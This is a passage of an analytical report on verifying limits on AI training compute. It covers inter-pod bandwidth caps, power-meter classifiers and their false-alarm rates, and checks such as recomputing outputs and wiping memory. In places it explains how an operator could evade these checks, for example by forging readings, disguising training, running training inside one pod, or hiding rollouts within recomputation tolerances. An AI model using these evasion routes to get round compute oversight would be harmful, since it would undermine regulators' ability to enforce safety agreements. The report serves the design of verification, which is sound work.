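| 100 | 99 | 303 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 989 | 275 | 78% |

With 10 prohibited runs, the regulator would have 316 alarms to investigate. At 18 inspections a year, as under the last US–Russian arms treaty, that would take more than 17 years. A less sensitive classifier would raise fewer alarms but miss more training.

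A real data centre would also run some permitted training, such as small experiments. If 500 of the 10,000 jobs were permitted training, the number of alarms would rise from 316 to almost 800. The classifier would correctly label these jobs as training, but it can't detect whether a job is part of a run above the legal threshold.

The example understates the number of false alarms because it gives each job only one verdict. The 3.06% rate applies to each 30-second window, and a day has 2,880 of them, so a chip doing honest work would produce about 88 false alarms daily. A regulator could remove most random errors by waiting for many flagged windows before acting. But an inference service that resembles training in one window probably resembles it in later ones too, so some honest operators would trigger alarms day after day.

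### Compared with a bandwidth limit

| | Inter-pod limit | Chip's own readings | Verifier's power meter | Cloud records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevents or detects? | Slows training across pods | Detects only | Detects only | Detects only |
| What it exposes | Little, or traffic volumes if metered | Chip activity, second by second | Power use, and possibly details of the model | Customers, job sizes and timing |
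| Whom the verifier must trust | Makers and inspectors of network equipment | Makers of the chip and its software, and often the operator | Its own meter and installers | The cloud provider |
| How it fails | Low-communication training, training inside one pod, undeclared links | Forged readings, disguised training, false alarms | Disguised training, similar-looking work | Private data centres, split runs that exchange little data |

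Prevention matters most when a cluster is large. 75,000 H100s can reach the European threshold in about four days, so a power meter that detects the training within minutes is of little use if the verifier needs a week to get inspectors into the building. A hard cap on interconnect bandwidth slows the run without anyone having to detect it, so it raises no false alarms.

Power measurements can reveal information that the operator wants to keep private. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work in which researchers reconstructed the structure of AI models, and even weights, from physical emissions. Slower sampling might reduce this risk, and a verifier may not need the fastest probe. When Gargiulo and Kulp cut their sampling rate by a factor of 256, accuracy fell only from 96.6% to 94.6%.

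### What combining signals would add

Power, utilisation and memory signals could help detect training inside a single pod, which an inter-pod bandwidth limit does not restrict, and could also expose forged readings. Rahman and Tajdari compared a desktop GPU's reported power with readings from a smart plug. During normal work, power at the wall rose by 0.97 watts for each one-watt increase the GPU reported. Some disguised runs also made the computer's main processor work harder, and the plug measured this extra power use while the GPU's sensors did not.

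A second test can reduce false alarms if its errors are independent of the first test's. Suppose the regulator in the 10-run example adds a test that catches 96% of training and wrongly flags 1% of other jobs. If the regulator acts only when both tests flag a job, the 306 false alarms fall to about three, and it still catches nine or ten of the prohibited runs. But power, utilisation and temperature all reflect the same activity, so tests based on them may not have independent errors. If the second test also flagged 30% of the honest jobs that the first had wrongly flagged, 92 false alarms would remain.

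Requiring both tests to agree also means that an operator has to defeat only one. If the regulator instead acts on an alarm from either test, the operator has to defeat both, but false alarms rise to about 400. More readings from the same software don't help against forgery, because an operator who can falsify one can probably falsify them all.

Power readings become much more informative when a verifier can re-run declared work, for example with records from network taps. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden computation a power reading would fail to rule out. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, so the verifier has to allow for a wide range of honest totals. On A100s, the hidden work could in the worst case reach 1.16 times the number of operations the chip could perform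 at full speed in its declared number format. The ratio can exceed one because hidden work may use a simpler, faster format. Re-running the declared work, along with other restrictions, reduced the ratio to 0.059 at best.

Even 5.9% is a lot in a large data centre. If the same fraction applied to 75,000 H100s, the hidden work could reach 10^25 operations in about 26 days. The two methods would complement each other in this case, because an inter-pod limit would make it harder to combine that computation into one model.

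Low-communication training may weaken the power signal at the data-centre meter as well as the network signal. The meter method depends on chips' power use rising and falling together. Low-communication training reduces traffic between pods by letting them run for long periods without synchronising, so their power cycles could drift apart and partly cancel out at the meter. Probes on individual chips should still detect the regular updates inside each pod, but the verifier would need probes in every pod, and the published tests have not yet covered more than one chip.

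## Workloads that bandwidth does not sort cleanly

A bandwidth limit works well when the jobs a regulator wants to stop send far more data between pods than the jobs it wants to allow. Pre-training a large model and answering text prompts fit that pattern, but some common kinds of training send very little data between pods, and some ordinary inference sends almost as much as pre-training.

### Reinforcement learning, step by step

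After pre-training, developers use reinforcement learning to make a model better at tasks such as mathematics and programming. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes this training as a loop. The software gives the model a batch of tasks, and the model writes several attempts at each one, called rollouts. A checker then scores the rollouts, for example by comparing the final answer with the correct one or by running the code the model wrote.

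In a common method, the software then subtracts the average score for a task from each attempt's score and divides by the spread of the scores. It adjusts the weights so that attempts with above-average scores become more likely. If every attempt at a task gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that task. The training chips then send the new weights to the chips that generate rollouts, and the loop starts again.

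In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way over the internet. In each round, contributors' machines generated 16 attempts at each of 256 problems. A central cluster then updated the model eight times, using 512 attempts each time.

Only the update resembles pre-training. Writing rollouts is inference, and it usually takes most of the time. *RollPacker* (2025) reports that rollouts took 71% of the time on one task, scoring 7% and updates 22%. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports that rollouts of up to 16,000 tokens took 84% of the time for a programming model and 91% for a mathematics model, and that the share rose above 95% with longer rollouts. Gholipour and colleagues measured only 49% to 58% in their own tests, where the answers were shorter.

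Inference's share of the time somewhat overstates its share of the arithmetic, because chips often sit idle while the longest rollouts finish. But Jaghouar and colleagues also counted operations, and found that inference used about 4.5 times as many as the updates, or about 82% of the run's total.

Reinforcement learning used to be a small part of a model's total training. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) puts it at 100,000 chip-hours for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, or 3.75% of the pre-training compute. The share is probably growing. In experiments with small models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share of total compute to use for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% at 50 million parameters to 28% at 680 million. If frontier models follow the same trend, a limit that restricts only pre-training will cover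 less and less of the training that makes a model capable.

### Sending the new weights

Rollouts are text, so they fit under a limit designed for text inference. The new weights are much larger. In the INTELLECT-2 run, sending the 62 GB model to the contributors took 14 minutes per round, at about 590 Mbit/s. The chips stayed busy during the transfer because they could generate useful rollouts with weights that were a round or two out of date.

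Developers can send far less than the whole model in each update. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of the weights used for inference do not change from one update to the next. Reinforcement learning changes each weight only slightly, and rounding to the 16-bit format used for inference removes any change smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight. The training chips keep a more precise copy, in which small changes add up until they are large enough to alter the 16-bit value. For a model with seven billion parameters, sending only the changed weights reduced each transfer from 14 GB to 140 MB, with no loss of accuracy.

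Miahi and Belilovsky tested models of up to seven billion parameters, but *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in large-model training. The table assumes the same hundredfold saving for every model and applies Scher and Thiergart's cap of 1 Mbit/s.

| Model | All weights | Time at 1 Mbit/s | Changed weights only | Time at 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 14 GB | 31 hours | 140 MB | 19 minutes |
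| INTELLECT-2, 32 billion | 62 GB | 5.7 days | 620 MB | 83 minutes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 810 GB | 75 days | 8.1 GB | 18 hours |

A round of INTELLECT-2 took the training cluster about 22 minutes, so this cap would slow a similar run roughly fourfold. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, a pod could receive new weights only about 40 times a month. Between deliveries, the pod would generate some 52,000 answers of 10,000 tokens each, while a round of INTELLECT-2 used 4,096. The developer would have more answers than it needed and very few chances to train the model on them. Nobody has shown how well a large model would learn under those conditions.

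Reinforcement learning also weakens the suggestion that fast openings for loading models should carry traffic only into a pod. A pod that generates rollouts needs to receive a lot of data but send only text, so an unsupervised inbound-only opening would meet its needs.

If computing the updates takes more than one pod, those pods have to combine their changes, and this traffic is heavier. Miahi and Belilovsky adapted DiLoCo to reinforcement learning and matched its results while sending much less data. Their seven-billion-parameter example still needed about 2.6 Gbit/s, or 2,600 times the cap, to keep the chips busy 90% of the time.

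### Fine-tuning a small part of a model

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a way to fine-tune an existing model with fewer computing resources. The developer freezes the original weights and adds a correction to some or all of the large matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices, and the software trains only those. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has square matrices with 16,384 rows and columns, or 268 million entries each. A rank-16 correction to one of these matrices has 2 × 16,384 × 16, or about 524,000, trainable entries, which is 0.2% as many.

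If the same fraction applied to the whole model, the gradient would shrink from 810 GB to about 1.6 GB. At the step time estimated for Meta's run, each pod would send about 260 MB/s instead of 131 GB/s. That is still around 2,000 times the 1 Mbit/s cap, so LoRA alone would not bring a run spread across many pods under it. But its savings would multiply with those from low-communication training.

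LoRA also needs much less memory, because the chips don't have to store gradients or optimiser state for the frozen weights. A developer could therefore fine-tune a very large model inside one pod, where an inter-pod limit has no effect.

### Training inside one pod

If each H100 performs 400 trillion useful operations per second, 128 of them perform about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP in a year. This exceeds the treaty draft's 10^24 limit but is well below the European and Californian thresholds.

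Some rules have lower thresholds for particular kinds of training. The draft treaty would ban fine-tuning above 10^23 FLOP, and US Executive Order 14110 set its reporting threshold at the same level for models trained mainly on biological sequences (Rahman lists both). The 128-chip pod reaches 10^23 FLOP in 23 days.

Manufacturers now sell larger and faster units. The next table uses the peak 16-bit speeds that Rahman gives for several of them, on the assumption that each runs at 40% of its peak.

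| Pod | Chips | FLOP in a year | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100s, as in the 2024 proposal | 128 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 230 days | 6.2 years |
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 2.0 × 10^24 | 180 days | 4.9 years |
| Huawei CloudMatrix384 | 384 | 2.9 × 10^24 | 130 days | 3.4 years |
| Nvidia DGX H100 SuperPOD | 256 | 3.2 × 10^24 | 110 days | 3.1 years |
| Google TPU v5p pod | 8,960 | 5.2 × 10^25 | 7 days | 70 days |

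The Google pod would reach California's threshold of 10^26 in slightly under two years. If all 9,216 chips that Google's network can now link were as fast as those in the GB200 rack, they would reach it in about 140 days. A rule that let a pod be as large as the manufacturer's largest fast-linked unit would therefore not enforce any of these thresholds.

Developers limit how long they train a model because a later run on better hardware would overtake a very long one. Rahman estimates that the longest worthwhile run is about four and a half months at the current rate of progress, but about two years if an agreement slowed progress sharply. In two years, the 128-chip pod could perform about as much computation as DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. An agreement that slowed progress would therefore make slow training inside a pod more attractive.

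Better methods also reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. Rahman cites an estimate that pre-training efficiency triples each year, so a pod that can't exceed a compute threshold may still produce steadily better models.

Reinforcement learning fits inside a pod even more easily than pre-training. The run that produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 100,000 chip-hours, which would take 128 chips of the same type about 33 days, although fitting a model that large into their memory would be tight. An operator allowed to serve a strong model could in principle spend a month improving it without any unusual traffic leaving the pod.

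### Inference split between machines

Some permitted work has the opposite problem. Reading a prompt mainly requires arithmetic, while writing an answer mainly requires fast access to memory, so large operators often run them on separate machines. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), by researchers at Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, describes this split as standard for large-scale serving.

The machines that write the answer need the KV cache as well as the text of the prompt. The cache holds two lists of numbers for every token in every layer, which the model calculates while reading and uses again for each new token it writes. *Topology-Aware Data Movement for Disaggregated GPU Inference* (2026) gives the size per token as 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number. For Llama 3 70B, that is 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2, or about 328 KB. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and the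 same number and size of key-value heads, so its cache takes up about 516 KB per token, roughly 240,000 times as much as the token itself.

A 4,000-token prompt for the 70-billion-parameter model produces 1.3 GB of stored context. Transferring it takes 26 milliseconds over a 50 GB/s network link and would take nearly three hours at 1 Mbit/s.

*Prefill-as-a-Service* measured how fast a server with eight H200s produces stored context when reading 32,000-token prompts. The last column scales the results to 128 chips.

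| Model | Eight chips | 128 chips |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 7.5 GB/s | 120 GB/s |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.2 GB/s | 67 GB/s |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 1.0 GB/s | 17 GB/s |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 0.58 GB/s | 9.3 GB/s |
| Kimi Linear | 0.48 GB/s | 7.7 GB/s |
| Ring-2.5-1T | 0.32 GB/s | 5.2 GB/s |

A pod processing prompts for MiniMax-M2.5 would send almost as much data per second as a pod training Llama, which sends 131 GB/s when it shares its full gradient at every step. A regulator who measured only the data rate could not tell the two apart.

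The last four models in the table produce less data because most of their layers keep a fixed-size summary or store only recent tokens, instead of storing the whole context. Even so, the lowest rate is about 400 times the 13 MB/s of the low-communication Llama run. Total traffic may not fall either. *Topology-Aware Data Movement* points out that demand depends on how many requests a service handles at once and how long they are, and smaller caches let operators handle more requests at once.

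The transfers already take a noticeable amount of time. *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) analysed a week of records from an Alibaba application and found that moving the context typically took 1.1 times as long as reading the prompt. AI agents can make this worse. When an agent receives the result of a web search, the system may move the context of the agent's entire history to another machine, although only the result is new.

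Operators have had little reason to reduce this traffic. *Beyond the Buzz* (2025) calculated that data centres already have enough bandwidth to move stored context without delaying answers, partly because a system can transfer one layer's context while it calculates the next layer's.

A 176-chip pod, large enough for both halves of DeepSeek's service, would keep these transfers inside the limit, but it could perform about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP in a year if the chips were H100s. Some operators would also lose efficiency from using a single pod. *Prefill-as-a-Service* models a service that reads long prompts on 32 faster chips in one cluster and writes answers in another. It estimates that this arrangement handles about 15% more requests than a single cluster of equal cost. The link between the clusters would carry an average of 13 Gbit/s, or 13,000 times the proposed cap.

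A regulator could instead allow a fast one-way link from the reading pod to the writing pod, since the context travels only in that direction. The inspector would have to make sure such links never form a loop, because pods joined in a ring could combine their gradients even if each sent data only to the next one.

### Video, experiments and simulation

Agents that operate a computer receive frequent screenshots or video of the screen, so they need far more incoming bandwidth than a chatbot. If a rack serves 1,000 such agents and receives a 200 KB screenshot for each one every five seconds, its incoming traffic is 40 MB/s. Lucid Computing estimates a similar 30 to 60 MB/s for a busy rack handling many images, but neither figure is a measurement.

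The same allowance would be useful for reinforcement learning. At 40 MB/s, the changed weights for Llama 3.1 405B would arrive in about three and a half minutes instead of 18 hours. Separate caps on incoming and outgoing data can't solve this problem, because screenshots and new weights are both incoming. A verifier might have to license computer-using agents separately or inspect their incoming data more closely.

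Most research experiments are small training runs, and many would fit inside a pod. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* describes a study that used more than 400,000 chip-hours, much of it on models with eight billion parameters. Individual runs at that size took up to 16,000 chip-hours, or about five days on 128 chips. At 40% of peak speed, 128 of the study's GB200 chips would perform around 5 × 10^22 FLOP in that time. The treaty draft would allow but monitor training of this size, and a bandwidth limit would not reveal it.

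Experiments on how training behaves across thousands of chips need fast links between pods, so they would have to run on a licensed cluster.

Scientific simulations can need fast links for a different reason. A weather model divides the atmosphere into blocks and gives each chip one or more. Air, heat and moisture move between blocks, so the chips have to exchange the values along the edges at every time step. If a pod simulates an area of 1,000 by 1,000 grid cells, with 100 levels and ten quantities per cell, its outermost cells hold about 16 MB at four bytes per number. At ten time steps per second, the pod sends 160 MB/s, more than a thousand times the 1 Mbit/s cap.

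That example is hypothetical, and no published test has measured simulations under an inter-pod limit. Simulations also have a regular rhythm like that of training, so power meter readings might not distinguish the two either.

### Could reinforcement learning continue under a limit?

One verification researcher has argued that the limits proposed so far might barely slow AI development, because so much of reinforcement learning is inference. Monitored data centres could keep generating rollouts, and a developer would need only a small amount of unmonitored computing to update the weights. The monitored data centres would have to receive the new weights and send out the rollouts, but the researcher thought existing prototypes allowed enough bandwidth for both.

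INTELLECT-2 supports the first part of this argument, since contributors with ordinary internet connections did most of the computing. But updating the model still took about 18% of the operations. At that ratio, a developer that hid 5% of its chips and used them for updates could keep up with rollouts from about another 23% of its chips. Some planners hope to limit unmonitored computing to 0.1% of the world's total, which could keep up with rollouts from less than another 0.5%. Jaghouar and colleagues expect inference to take a larger share of the computing, which would let the same hidden chips keep up with more rollouts.

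The argument also depends heavily on the bandwidth cap. At Lucid Computing's 125 MB/s, the changed weights for Llama 3.1 405B would reach a rack in about a minute, and reinforcement learning could probably continue with almost no slowdown. At 1 Mbit/s they would take 18 hours, so saying that the cap would "barely slow" reinforcement learning seems too strong for the largest models, at least with the methods published so far.

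The researcher proposed combining bandwidth limits with a stronger check on what the chips are doing. The researcher thought any one of three such checks would probably make training impractical with current methods, and that developers might need at least a year to find new methods. That estimate assumes AI systems don't greatly speed up the search.

One check is to recompute a sample of the outputs with the declared model. Rollouts would fail this test because they come from a different model that keeps changing. But even the declared model's outputs don't always match exactly when recomputed, so the researcher assumed that about 1% of a data centre's output could differ without raising suspicion, and that a developer might hide rollouts within this margin. A commenter objected that the 1% applies to individual tokens. An answer written by the wrong model would differ from the declared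 model's answer in far more than 1% of its tokens, so checking whole answers would leave much less room to hide rollouts.

Commenters also thought that operators could remove most of the randomness. An early attempt to make outputs exactly repeatable slowed inference by about 60%, but the AI company Thinking Machines has since reported a slowdown of 5%. A more serious objection is that the verifier might need the operator's weights. Researchers are working on ways to split a model into a small private part and a larger part that is useless without it. Cryptographic proofs could remove the need to share any weights, but in one small test they took more than a million times as long as the inference. Checking very few tokens might make such proofs practical, although a proof that covered a long prompt could take thousands of times longer.

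A second check is to erase each pod's memory regularly and reload only approved models. This would work well with a bandwidth cap, because the pod would have to receive all the accumulated changes to the model again after every wipe. Miahi and Belilovsky cite earlier work in which reinforcement learning eventually altered 5% to 30% of a model's parameters. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is 40 to 240 GB, which would take about four days to three weeks to send at 1 Mbit/s. A daily wipe would erase the model before the transfer finished. Daily wipes would be less effective against LoRA, since a 1.6 GB correction could arrive in three and a half hours.

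Wiping memory reliably is still difficult. In an initial test by Amodo, it reportedly took about 24 hours per rack and may have left more than 100 TB of storage untouched. One suggestion is to keep permanent storage outside the racks, which might shorten the process to 43 minutes. A daily wipe would then take up about 3% of an operator's computing time, but it would still be too slow for the researcher's original proposal of wiping every few minutes.

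The third check requires the operator to prove that its declared work accounts for nearly all the memory or computation in use. If the approved model and its working data fill the chips' memory, another model cannot fit. The timing and memory tests by Monfared and colleagues are an early step toward this kind of check.

The researcher at first doubted that anyone could develop these checks at short notice, but became more optimistic after talking to others in the field. A later note says that proof of memory and recomputed outputs are probably workable, and that some prototypes would likely be ready within months. That judgement does not cover memory wipes.
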